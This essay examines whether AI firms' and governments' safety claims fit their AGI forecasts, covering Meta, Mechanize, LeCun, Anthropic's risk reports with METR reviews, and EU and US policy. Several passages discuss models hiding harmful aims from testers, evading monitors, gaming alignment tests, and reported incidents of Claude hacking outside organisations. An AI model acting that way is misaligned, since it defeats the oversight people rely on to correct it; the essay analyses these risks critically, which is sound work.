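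Narayanan and Kapoor don't think each new model settles whether their view is right. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they found it strange that interest in their essay surged after people were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 don't refute their view. This makes their advice stable, but they need to name some other observation that would change their minds. A good candidate would be an AI company that hands most of its research to AI and speeds up severalfold, since this would test whether the limits on speed they describe hold where those limits are weakest.

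### Mechanize and faster automation

The founders of Mechanize had long timelines. They thought full automation might take 10 to 30 years, but wanted it as fast as possible. In its launch announcement, Mechanize said it would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". Models would practise long tasks with no clear criteria for success, and learn to coordinate with others and cope with interruptions.

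Three assumptions can make it consistent to dismiss near-term danger while building larger models. In its announcement, the company makes the first, betting that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary labour, not from "geniuses in a data center". On that view, AI spreads through the economy job by job, with no sudden leap to superintelligence. The other two are that the wealth is worth having sooner, and that getting it sooner doesn't make the transition much more dangerous.

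The founders, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, had all worked at Epoch AI. Fortune quotes Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, telling Besiroglu that this was "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI" and calling him a traitor. Her accusation assumes that he shared her view of the danger. If he didn't, his new job fitted his beliefs better than a job at a campaign group would have.

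A better objection is that Mechanize's forecast assumes obstacles will last even though the company sells tools to remove them. Mechanize said that current models were unreliable and had other serious shortcomings that put most of their economic value out of reach. Those shortcomings are a reason to expect full automation late, but the founders can't reassure people by assuming they will persist. They need to say how dangerous AI would be if Mechanize succeeded quickly.

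When Erdil and Besiroglu appeared on Patel's podcast in April 2025, Patel introduced them as expecting AGI in 2045 or later and not finding an intelligence explosion plausible. In 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and a 10–20% chance of an explosion within three years. The change in the median is modest, and the two milestones may not match exactly. His higher estimate of the chance of an explosion matters more for policy. Someone who considers an explosion practically impossible can favour speed without asking how much good holding back would do if one came. At 10–20%, Erdil can still favour speed, but he now needs to argue that holding back would do too little good in that case to outweigh its drawbacks.

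### The same-capability test

Mechanize's difficulty suggests a general test. When an actor says AI is safe, it must mean the same AI system as in its business plan.

To apply the test, a critic writes down what the safety claim assumes AI can't do and what the plan needs AI to do, with dates for both. Suppose a company says its agents can't be dangerous because they lose track of any plan after a few hours. It also tells investors that next year's agents will run a department for a month. Both statements may be true, but the company's reason for safety will no longer apply once next year's agents arrive. The company can pass the test by limiting its claim to today's agents and saying what will keep next year's safe, or by giving a reason for safety that doesn't depend on the agents being weak, such as a monitoring system that would still work on stronger ones.

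To show a mismatch, a critic needs a description of what the money is supposed to produce. A large budget alone is weak evidence of what a company believes, and a bigger model may only be better at choosing advertisements. The same applies to a government that dismisses AGI while paying for data centres.

### Meta's statements to investors and the public

In his July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Mark Zuckerberg defended Meta's policy of letting anyone download its Llama models. He argued that since models learn from information already on the internet, people should ask whether a model enables more harm than a search engine does. He added that if everyone has similar models, institutions with more computing power can keep bad actors in check. About a week later, he told investors that training Llama 4 would probably take almost ten times as much compute as Llama 3, and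 that later models would need even more. Six months earlier, he had announced that Meta's long-term goal was general intelligence.

The comparison with a search engine fails the same-capability test. It may have been right for the Llama models of 2024, but a general intelligence, which Meta was spending money to build, could work out things that aren't on the internet. The argument about institutions with more compute does better on the test because it depends on who has the stronger AI, however capable that AI is. It could still be false, since attacking may be easier than defending. It also covers only people who misuse AI, not a model that pursues its own aims.

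A year later, Zuckerberg's safety statement and business plan concerned the same system. In *Personal Superintelligence*, published in July 2025, he wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight" and that it would raise "novel safety concerns". He said Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about which models it released openly. He also told investors the same day that superintelligence was in sight. He had become more cautious about open release, as we should expect when a plan becomes more ambitious.

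The remaining question is whether Meta took enough precautions. On an investor call that October, Zuckerberg said some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five to seven years or longer, and that Meta was building capacity early to be ready for the most optimistic case. A company that prepares for superintelligence arriving early should also have safety plans for it. Meta's February 2025 safety framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not AI escaping human control. The company had begun to address this by early 2026, when it joined Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies.

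In October, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Meta's capital spending had nearly doubled in a year. On the investor call, Zuckerberg said he planned to make Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, ten times as efficient in its use of compute within a year, and hoped for large profits from it within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). An agent that runs errands needs access to people's accounts but doesn't need to be smarter than they are. If Meta described the dangers of Muse as leaked data and botched purchases, that would fit its plan for Muse but not the capacity it is building in case superintelligence comes early.

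### LeCun's scepticism

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI soon threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He also wrote that year that researchers would need at least the hint of a design for an AI smarter than a house cat before worrying about how to control AI much smarter than people. LeCun didn't set Meta's budget, so the company's spending isn't evidence that he contradicted himself. He thought that larger language models would never reach human-level intelligence, and he said so while Meta was building them. An employee's opinion becomes the company's only if the company adopts it, for example in a letter to legislators.

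LeCun's own position is coherent for a different reason. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, is trying to build AI that learns how the physical world works and uses this to plan. If it succeeds, his argument about the cat will no longer apply, because he will have the design he said was missing. But *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, his 2022 paper, contains a second argument, proposing agents that choose actions by minimising a set of cost functions, some of which designers would fix permanently. This argument is about the system he intends to build, so it passes the test. Critics have to dispute it directly, most obviously by doubting that designers can write cost functions without loopholes that a very capable planner would find.

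### Anthropic's reassurances

Anthropic warns about future AI more than Meta does, but it also publishes reassurances about its current models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 list by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin of conduct that he thought conflicted with Anthropic's warnings. The list included Anthropic's written statement to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that the model had misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this statement. The list also included deals for $500 billion of compute and the statement that Claude now leads 26% of AI development tasks.

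Even if the letter had been right about the incidents, it would have covered only the models involved, and the compute is for their successors. So the letter doesn't contradict the spending, but Anthropic couldn't have used it to justify the spending. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace, and accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

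Anthropic's better defence is that it doesn't normally extend its reassurances to future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) wrote that most current models were "pretty well aligned" and that he remained very worried about later ones. These views are consistent because they are about different systems. Anthropic's formal risk reports also separate current models from future ones by stating a cut-off date.

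### How a claim of low risk expires

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that was slightly stronger overall. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that the rating in February was "very low".

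Three METR researchers checked the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

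A low rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities holds only while those limits remain, and Anthropic is working to remove them. In the same risk report, the company says it has strong incentives to make its models substitute as fully as possible for its technical staff, including their scientific judgement. Under the same-capability test, the low rating can't count in favour of training or using the next, stronger model.

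A stronger model also makes reassuring test results worth less. The first of the report's eight main claims is that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without anyone noticing, and many of the others depend on it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training has produced a dangerously misaligned model, that tests would expose such a model 90% of the time, and that a well-aligned model always passes. After a clean result, the chance of misalignment is

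(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If the next model is better at hiding and tests would expose it only 30% of the time, the same clean result leaves about a 7.2% chance that it is misaligned. Suppose also that a misaligned version of the old model would have had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a misaligned version of the new one has a 20% chance. The overall risk rises from about 1 in 9,100 to 1 in 69, roughly 130 times as high, although training is no worse and the test results are identical. These inputs are invented, but they show how quickly a low rating can go out of date. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

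New evidence about the same model can also weaken a claim. When Anthropic published the report, it hadn't reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK test. The METR reviewers used only the report, so they couldn't take Anthropic's later findings into account.

Anthropic's previous report shows how soon a safety claim can become outdated. Its argument about automated research covered only Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. By the time METR published that review in May 2026, Anthropic had announced the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, which needed a new argument. METR accepted the "very low" rating for Opus 4.6 but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which the company counted a missing answer as a no. METR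 instead relied on later evidence of what the model couldn't do, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

### What would renew the claim

To renew the claim for a stronger model, a company can show either that the model is still too weak to cause a catastrophe or that something else makes it safe. Showing that a model is too weak is becoming harder. In its June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 (2026), METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this was a judgement based on several kinds of evidence. According to METR's June 2026 progress report, AI agents can now recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people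 weeks.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company in that position should already be preparing a safety argument that doesn't depend on its models being weak. The table lists what could replace each part of the old argument.

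| Reason for thinking the risk is low | How a stronger model weakens it | Evidence that would renew it |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't carry out a catastrophic plan | It may now have the skills | Tasks based on each route to catastrophe that the new model fails, even when testers do all they can to help it succeed |
| It can't hide bad aims from testers | A clean result means less | Trials in which one team trains a model to hide a harmful aim and another team, not knowing the aim, finds it |
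| Monitors would catch it | It may learn to evade them | The share of attempts that monitors catch when the new model is told to evade them |
| Training gave it good aims | It may have learned only to pass the tests | Good behaviour in situations unlike any in training |

The last row is the hardest to fill. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies publish scores on alignment tests, but nobody can easily tell whether training has taught the models to game them. She also thinks it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be even a few months ahead, which is a reason to give any renewed claim an early expiry date.

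Outsiders also need to see the evidence. METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), a later model, relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a good reason for secrecy if racing is dangerous, but the public then has to trust METR's reading of material that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

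A renewed claim has to come before the company starts using the model, because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before it reaches customers. METR gave its verdict on the July models 97 days after the cut-off date, and had evaluated Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. If Anthropic voluntarily assessed its next model at the stages Amodei's proposed law would require, and let outside reviewers finish before its researchers began using the model, it would no longer rely on a verdict about weaker models.

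## Forecasts and policies of governments

An interviewer could ask Amodei why Anthropic's spending seemed not to fit his forecast, and he could answer for both, but nobody can answer for a whole government. One official gives the forecast in a speech, a different department drafts the law, and legislators who never endorsed the forecast vote on it. By the time the law applies, an election may have replaced most of these officials and legislators.

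### How consistent officials can make an inconsistent government

Suppose three ministers decide by majority vote whether to make companies test their AI models.

| | Is powerful AI coming soon? | If it is, would compulsory testing be worth it? | Adopt compulsory testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Economy minister | Yes | No | No |
| Science minister | No | Yes | No |
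| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each minister's view is coherent, but the cabinet as a whole expects powerful AI soon, thinks testing would then be worth it, and votes against testing. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting procedure will always give complete and consistent answers if it counts all members equally, handles every question in the same way and accepts any coherent set of individual views.

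A government's AI forecasts and policies may conflict without anyone being at fault, even though the same mismatch would be damning in a person. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle similarly argued in *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"* (1992) that it makes little sense to speak of what a legislature as a whole intended. In a coalition, partners may also let a leader make a bold forecast as long as it commits them to nothing.

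It is safest to attribute a forecast to the person who gave it, rather than to their government, unless officials have built it into something that other officials must act on, such as a budget assumption or an official threat assessment.

A critic can pair each dated statement with the legal instrument that followed, its funding or staffing, and the date it takes effect, which determines whether it passes the timing test. The critic also needs the date of adoption to tell whose beliefs the instrument reflects. A law that takes effect this year may reflect what legislators expected three years ago, so a critic should compare a new forecast with the next decision the same body was free to make.

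### Von der Leyen's forecast

Ursula von der Leyen is president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), given in Paris that February, she said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), given in May, she adopted this forecast as her own, with almost the same date. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and "now we expect this to happen already next year".

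She used this forecast to argue for a more flexible EU budget. The EU had allocated 90% of its spending in advance, and the flexible part came to less than 4%. Her advice fits her forecast, but it would fit almost any other, and she also cited floods and heatwaves as reasons for it. The next budget starts in 2028, two years after the date she gave for near-human reasoning, but that delay is tolerable for a measure meant to help Europe adapt to whatever comes afterwards.

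The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind her statement. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission replied about three months later, citing the scientific literature and four people: Amodei, Altman, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award.

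In November more than 70 scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement. In their letter, quoted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they wrote that she had relied on Amodei, Huang and Altman, whose claims they called "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". They did not list Bengio, another of her sources, who has no AI product to sell and has spent years warning about the technology. Her reliance on him weakens the charge that she was repeating marketing, but the opinions of four people are still weak evidence for a predicted date.

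In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year. The spokesperson said the comment meant only that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that responsible planning involves "preparing for different scenarios". The spokesperson could fairly reject the phrase "human-level AI", because the President made the weaker claim that AI would approach human reasoning. But "we expect this to happen already next year" is a forecast with a date, and the spokesperson in effect withdrew it.

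The record should therefore contain two forecasts, the dated one from May and the vaguer one from November. The vaguer one has better support as the Commission's own view. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) quotes the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expected the next generation of models to "unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane signed the letter and object to the plan for the same reason, but their quotation also shows that the expectation of fast progress was not confined to one speech.

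### The delay to the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery. Companies offering AI for these uses must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. Most of the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the rest a year later.

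On 19 November 2025, nine days after the scientists' letter, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, signed the resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July 2026. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

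| Statement | Instrument | Money or staff | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some expect" near-human reasoning within a year (February 2025) | AI investment plan | $206 billion, much of it private | No single date |
| "We expect" it next year (May 2025) | More flexible EU budget | More than the present 4% free to move | 2028 |
| Standards and national authorities aren't ready (November 2025) | Delay to high-risk duties | Savings of €297–433 million from the whole package | December 2027 and August 2028 |
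| General-purpose models carry systemic risks (July 2026) | Enforcement of the rules for those models | 38 extra staff | August 2026 |

Fortune's *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025) reports the investment plan, which was announced on the day of the Paris speech. The plan is weak evidence about timelines, because a government that expected slow progress might also want to catch up with America.

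The Commission's 38 new posts probably don't show that anyone there had changed their forecast. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported them just after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. But the Commission had asked for 53 posts eight months earlier, 38 of them new and 15 filled by moving existing staff. It wanted them mainly because the Omnibus would transfer some supervision from national authorities to Brussels.

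### Whether the Commission's reasons are enough

The Commission gave practical reasons for the delay. Member states were late in naming the authorities and testing bodies that the law needs, and companies lacked technical standards explaining how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first of the high-risk standards only in October 2026. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) blamed the late standards mainly on industry, which helps to write them. CGTN's *Top European companies urge European Commission to halt AI Act* (2025) reported that the heads of 44 large companies asked for a two-year pause in the same month as that letter.

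The Commission's best defence is that the duties it delayed, those for high-risk uses of AI, are the part of the law least related to near-human AI. Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their use, and address risks that include loss of control. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission began enforcing them on schedule in August 2026. Someone who expected a leap in capabilities could reasonably put them first.

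But the forecast also makes the delay riskier. If AI approaches human reasoning in 2026, employers and banks will presumably hand it more decisions in 2026 and 2027, when the duties won't apply to most of them. The Commission explained why companies would have found it hard to comply, but not why job applicants could do without the protection for 16 more months. The whole package, of which the delay is only one part, would save an estimated less than one euro per EU resident, though the Commission also expects benefits it couldn't quantify.

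A partial delay would have fitted the forecast better. A company can keep records and let a person review a rejected application without waiting for a technical standard, so the EU could have started with duties like these. The Commission didn't compare such options in an impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical and said there were no alternatives worth testing. Officials would have had to state in that assessment how widely they expected employers to use AI by December 2027.

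Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, signed with other organisations, disputes that the changes were merely technical. From the opposite side, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay does not fix this, so Brussels "only bought (itself) more time".

The slowness of law is a weaker excuse here than usual, because European institutions can evidently act within a short timeline when they agree. The EU took about three years to adopt the AI Act but under eight months to amend it. The amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and that ban has applied since 2 December 2026, little more than a year after the Commission's proposal.

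The Commission's reasons therefore make the delay consistent with its vaguer November forecast, but not with von der Leyen's May forecast, which gave a date. She bears more responsibility for this inconsistency than the Parliament or the Council, which never adopted her forecast. She hasn't become more cautious since. ICT Business' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* reports that in June 2026, three weeks before the delay became law, she wrote that AI was developing exponentially.

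### What the Biden administration expected

Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's special adviser on AI, gave an interview to the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein in March 2025, six weeks after leaving the White House. The episode was titled *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, but Buchanan was more cautious. He disliked the term AGI and wasn't sure that a system able to do almost any mental task would exist within about four years, though he expected something like it.

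Klein compared this expectation with what the administration had done. He was least satisfied with its work on jobs, where he could find no plan that matched the scale of the forecast. Buchanan replied that a government has to understand a problem before it acts on it. That is a fair reason to study the labour market first, but someone who expects near-AGI within four years also has to say when that study will be finished.

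The administration had done more in other areas. In October 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips to China. A year later Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, and his government set up an AI Safety Institute, which tested models only if companies agreed. In January 2025, in its last week, the administration published a rule limiting chip exports to most of the world. The compulsory measures mostly restricted foreign buyers, while American companies had to report their work but could continue it. This pattern would make sense if the administration assumed that the worst outcome of early AGI was China getting it first. Buchanan did stress the importance of an American lead, but that assumption doesn't explain why there was no plan for jobs.

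An administration that expects AGI after it leaves office also has to consider which of its policies its successor will keep. The example measure from the threshold formula gains 4 if AI comes early and loses 1 if it comes late, which gives a threshold of 20%. If there is an even chance that the next president repeals the measure before it is needed but after the loss of 1 has been incurred, the expected gain in the early case falls to 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1, or 1.5, and the threshold doubles to 40%. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, and in May 2025 his Commerce Department dropped the worldwide chip rule two days before companies had to comply with it. Fear of repeal can therefore justify modest executive action, but it is also a reason to seek a law from Congress, which is harder to undo.

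Buchanan gave his forecast after the administration had chosen its policies, so it can't show what the administration believed at the time. He also couldn't speak for the Treasury or the Labor Department. The episode's title attributed the belief to "the government", but Buchanan could vouch only for himself and the people he had worked with.

### Sacks and the race with China

In August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's chief AI adviser at the time, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. According to those narratives, one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but Sacks argued that the leading models were bunching together. In the same post, he called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself" and said that competition among the leading models would help America win the AI race. The White House had published a plan called *Winning the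 Race* a month earlier.

A government can consider AGI overhyped and still have reason to race for AI market share. The White House plan argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily, and a country can want those advantages even if AGI is decades away.

The administration's decisions on chip exports show which race it had in mind. It stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. In December Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking a quarter of the proceeds. Selling chips makes sense if the race is for market share because, as Sacks argued, it keeps Chinese developers using American hardware and takes customers from Huawei. But if the first country to build AGI gains a decisive advantage, selling chips gives China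 what it most lacks. The December decision therefore fits Sacks's forecast better than Buchanan's.

Others in the administration took short timelines more seriously. In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the work of Kokotajlo, whose scenario describes AI research speeding itself up in 2027. Asked whether the government might call for a pause, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In the race he described, stopping could mean subjection to a rival's AI, which makes the chip sales much harder to defend.

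### The measures of June 2026

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published on the legal site Lawfare that October, notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and didn't let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies now face something close to a licensing system, as the article's title suggests.

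Officials could have taken these measures without believing that AGI is imminent, even though the measures appear to reverse Sacks's position. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the government acted over national security concerns, and that Anthropic and its partners say its Mythos model can find unknown security flaws and chain them together without human help. A model like that is dangerous to a power grid even if AGI is far off. The action is evidence of what officials thought about hacking in 2026, but it provides almost no evidence of when they expect AGI.

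Option value is harder to reconcile with the decision on chips. The government could let Anthropic's models return after 19 days, but it can't recall chips once they are in a Chinese data centre. That is a reason to be more careful with chips, but the administration was stricter with the models. Allies also lost access to the models, and the Commission's spokesperson responded that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, 2026). The administration could answer that Mythos was an immediate danger while the H200 was an older chip, or that it learned between December and June how well models can hack. The second answer would also be a reason to reconsider the chip sales.

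### Which records would explain a mismatch

A gap between a government's forecast and its policy can mean that officials disagree, that they are hedging, that they have changed their minds, or that nobody meant the forecast seriously. The documents officials produce should differ in each case.

| Explanation | Records to look for |
|---|---|
| Divided state | Written objections between departments, or different departments planning around different dates |
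| Hedge | Plans for both early and late AI, with money for each and a stated trigger for switching |
| Change of mind | A new assessment dated after the forecast and before the new policy |
| Empty words | No supporting document from before the speech, and no later decision that used the forecast |

The Commission defended itself by saying it was preparing for different scenarios, so it should be able to produce them. Its reply to the ICCL suggests that the forecast was empty words. The ICCL found, and RTÉ also reported, that at least one link in the reply came from ChatGPT, so staff may have looked for support only after someone asked for it. They could also have used a chatbot to find a reference they already knew. Evidence dated before 20 May 2025 in the speech's drafting file would settle the matter. The comments that Commission departments exchanged on the Omnibus would show whether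 anyone mentioned the forecast. Probably nobody did, because the speech was about the budget and officials responsible for digital policy wrote the delay.

For the June measures, the most useful evidence would be the results of a government test of Anthropic's models done before 12 June. If the test found hacking abilities that officials hadn't expected, they had a good reason to change their minds. If the Commerce Department acted against objections from the White House, the government was divided. It would also help to know why the restriction was lifted, since lifting it because a safeguard had been repaired would imply a different view of the danger than lifting it because customers complained. But *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by The Information in November, suggests that outsiders will have to wait for this information.

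The records behind Buchanan's interview will take longer to become available. Under American law, the public can generally request a president's papers five years after the president leaves office, but the president can withhold confidential advice for up to twelve years. Biden's papers will open to requests in January 2030 at the earliest, about a year after the end of the period in which Buchanan expected something like AGI.

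## Telling self-deception from strategy and honest disagreement

A critic usually has to explain a mismatch between a company's timelines and its policy recommendations from public evidence, because nobody can request a company's internal papers the way they can a former president's. Five explanations are common, and each predicts something the others don't.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
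|---|---|
| Unstated values | The actor can name the value when asked, and it also explains choices unrelated to AI |
| Changed views | The mismatch disappears once a critic puts the statements in date order |
| Divided organisation | Each person's own statements fit together, and only the organisation's don't |
| Cheap talk | The forecast changes with the audience, and private plans ignore it |
| Motivated reasoning | The forecast is the same in private, but the actor settles nearly every doubtful point in its own favour |

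Cheap talk and motivated reasoning are the easiest to confuse, because both serve the actor's interests. Someone who exaggerates strategically still has a real estimate and uses it for budgets and private advice, while someone who has talked themselves into a convenient view believes it and has no other estimate. Asking whether an executive is sincere can therefore expose cheap talk but not motivated reasoning.

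### How people come to believe what suits them

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed decades of psychological experiments and argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and adopt it only if they succeed. But their desired conclusion biases the search for support by affecting which memories, rules and evidence come to mind. They don't notice this, so they keep an "illusion of objectivity".

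In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described serious risks. Men showed no such difference, although they had presumably heard the same things about caffeine before. In a later experiment, people who had reason to dislike a caffeine study rated its methods as less sound, but they still recognised which parts were stronger.

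An intelligent executive will therefore have respectable arguments for a convenient view, so good arguments don't rule out motivated reasoning. Kunda detects it by giving people with opposite interests the same evidence, or by giving the same people evidence that points in opposite directions. Outsiders can sometimes make the second kind of comparison. Anthropic counted missing answers to its staff survey as "no", which presumably supported its low risk rating. If Anthropic did the same in a survey where this made the models look more dangerous, the choice would be careless rather than motivated.

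People choose how much coffee to drink, just as AI executives choose their jobs, so their existing beliefs might explain part of such results. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, avoided this problem by studying international debating competitions, which assign sides at random. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments between 2019 and 2021. Debaters learned the motion and their side, had 15 minutes to prepare, and answered questions just before the debate began. One motion was to regret the EU's introduction of free movement. For that motion, the researchers asked debaters how likely it was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. Accurate answers improved a debater's chance of winning a cash prize.

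Before they knew their sides, the two groups gave the same answers on average. After fifteen minutes of preparation, their answers differed by about seven percentage points, with each side thinking the facts that helped its case were more likely to be true. Debaters also became about six points more confident that teams on their side would win the other debates in the same round, which faith in their own skill can't explain. After an hour of listening to the other side, the gap was about five points on the facts and eight on which side would win. Schwardmann and colleagues raised the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 at two of the tournaments, with no clear effect. More experienced debaters were less biased about the facts but no less biased about which side would win.

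These effects are modest, about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. The researchers also found no significant effect, before the debates, on how debaters divided money between charities. But debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side got higher scores, so self-persuasion seems to help. The blog post *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people became more confident about their own test results when they learned that they could earn money by convincing others, and that confidence made them more convincing. An executive who has to win over investors, recruits and legislators has the same incentive to believe what they say. None of these experiments shows what happens to someone who argues one side for ten years.

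### An old test on AI forecasts

Researchers have tested AI predictions for one kind of wishful thinking. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* proposed the Maes–Garreau law, which holds that people predict a technology that might save them from death will arrive just within their own lifetimes. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala checked this on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If predictions were spread evenly over a 50-year span, 20% would land in that ten-year window by chance.

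The same paper concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like non-experts' forecasts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The result about lifetimes has better support. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used a later version of the data and found almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI.

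The test covers only the wish to avoid death, which isn't the main motive to worry about in a chief executive in 2026. AI Impacts suggested also checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. If wishful thinking shaped their forecasts, they would, and people who fear AI would expect it later. Soares and Kokotajlo fear it and expect it soon, so wishing for a long life can't explain their dates, though a wish to be proved right or to work on the most important problem in the world still could.

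### Whether the warnings came before the money

Critics of AI companies' warnings more often suspect strategy. Serazio argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (*Fortune*, 2026) that companies worth so much need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. Lennard points out in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (*The Intercept*, 2026) that the September warnings came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Others suspect big companies want rules only they could meet.

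Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all these stories clearly false. Part of his evidence is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the institute Soares now runs, about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which safety would suffer and hoped to get the competing organisations to cooperate.

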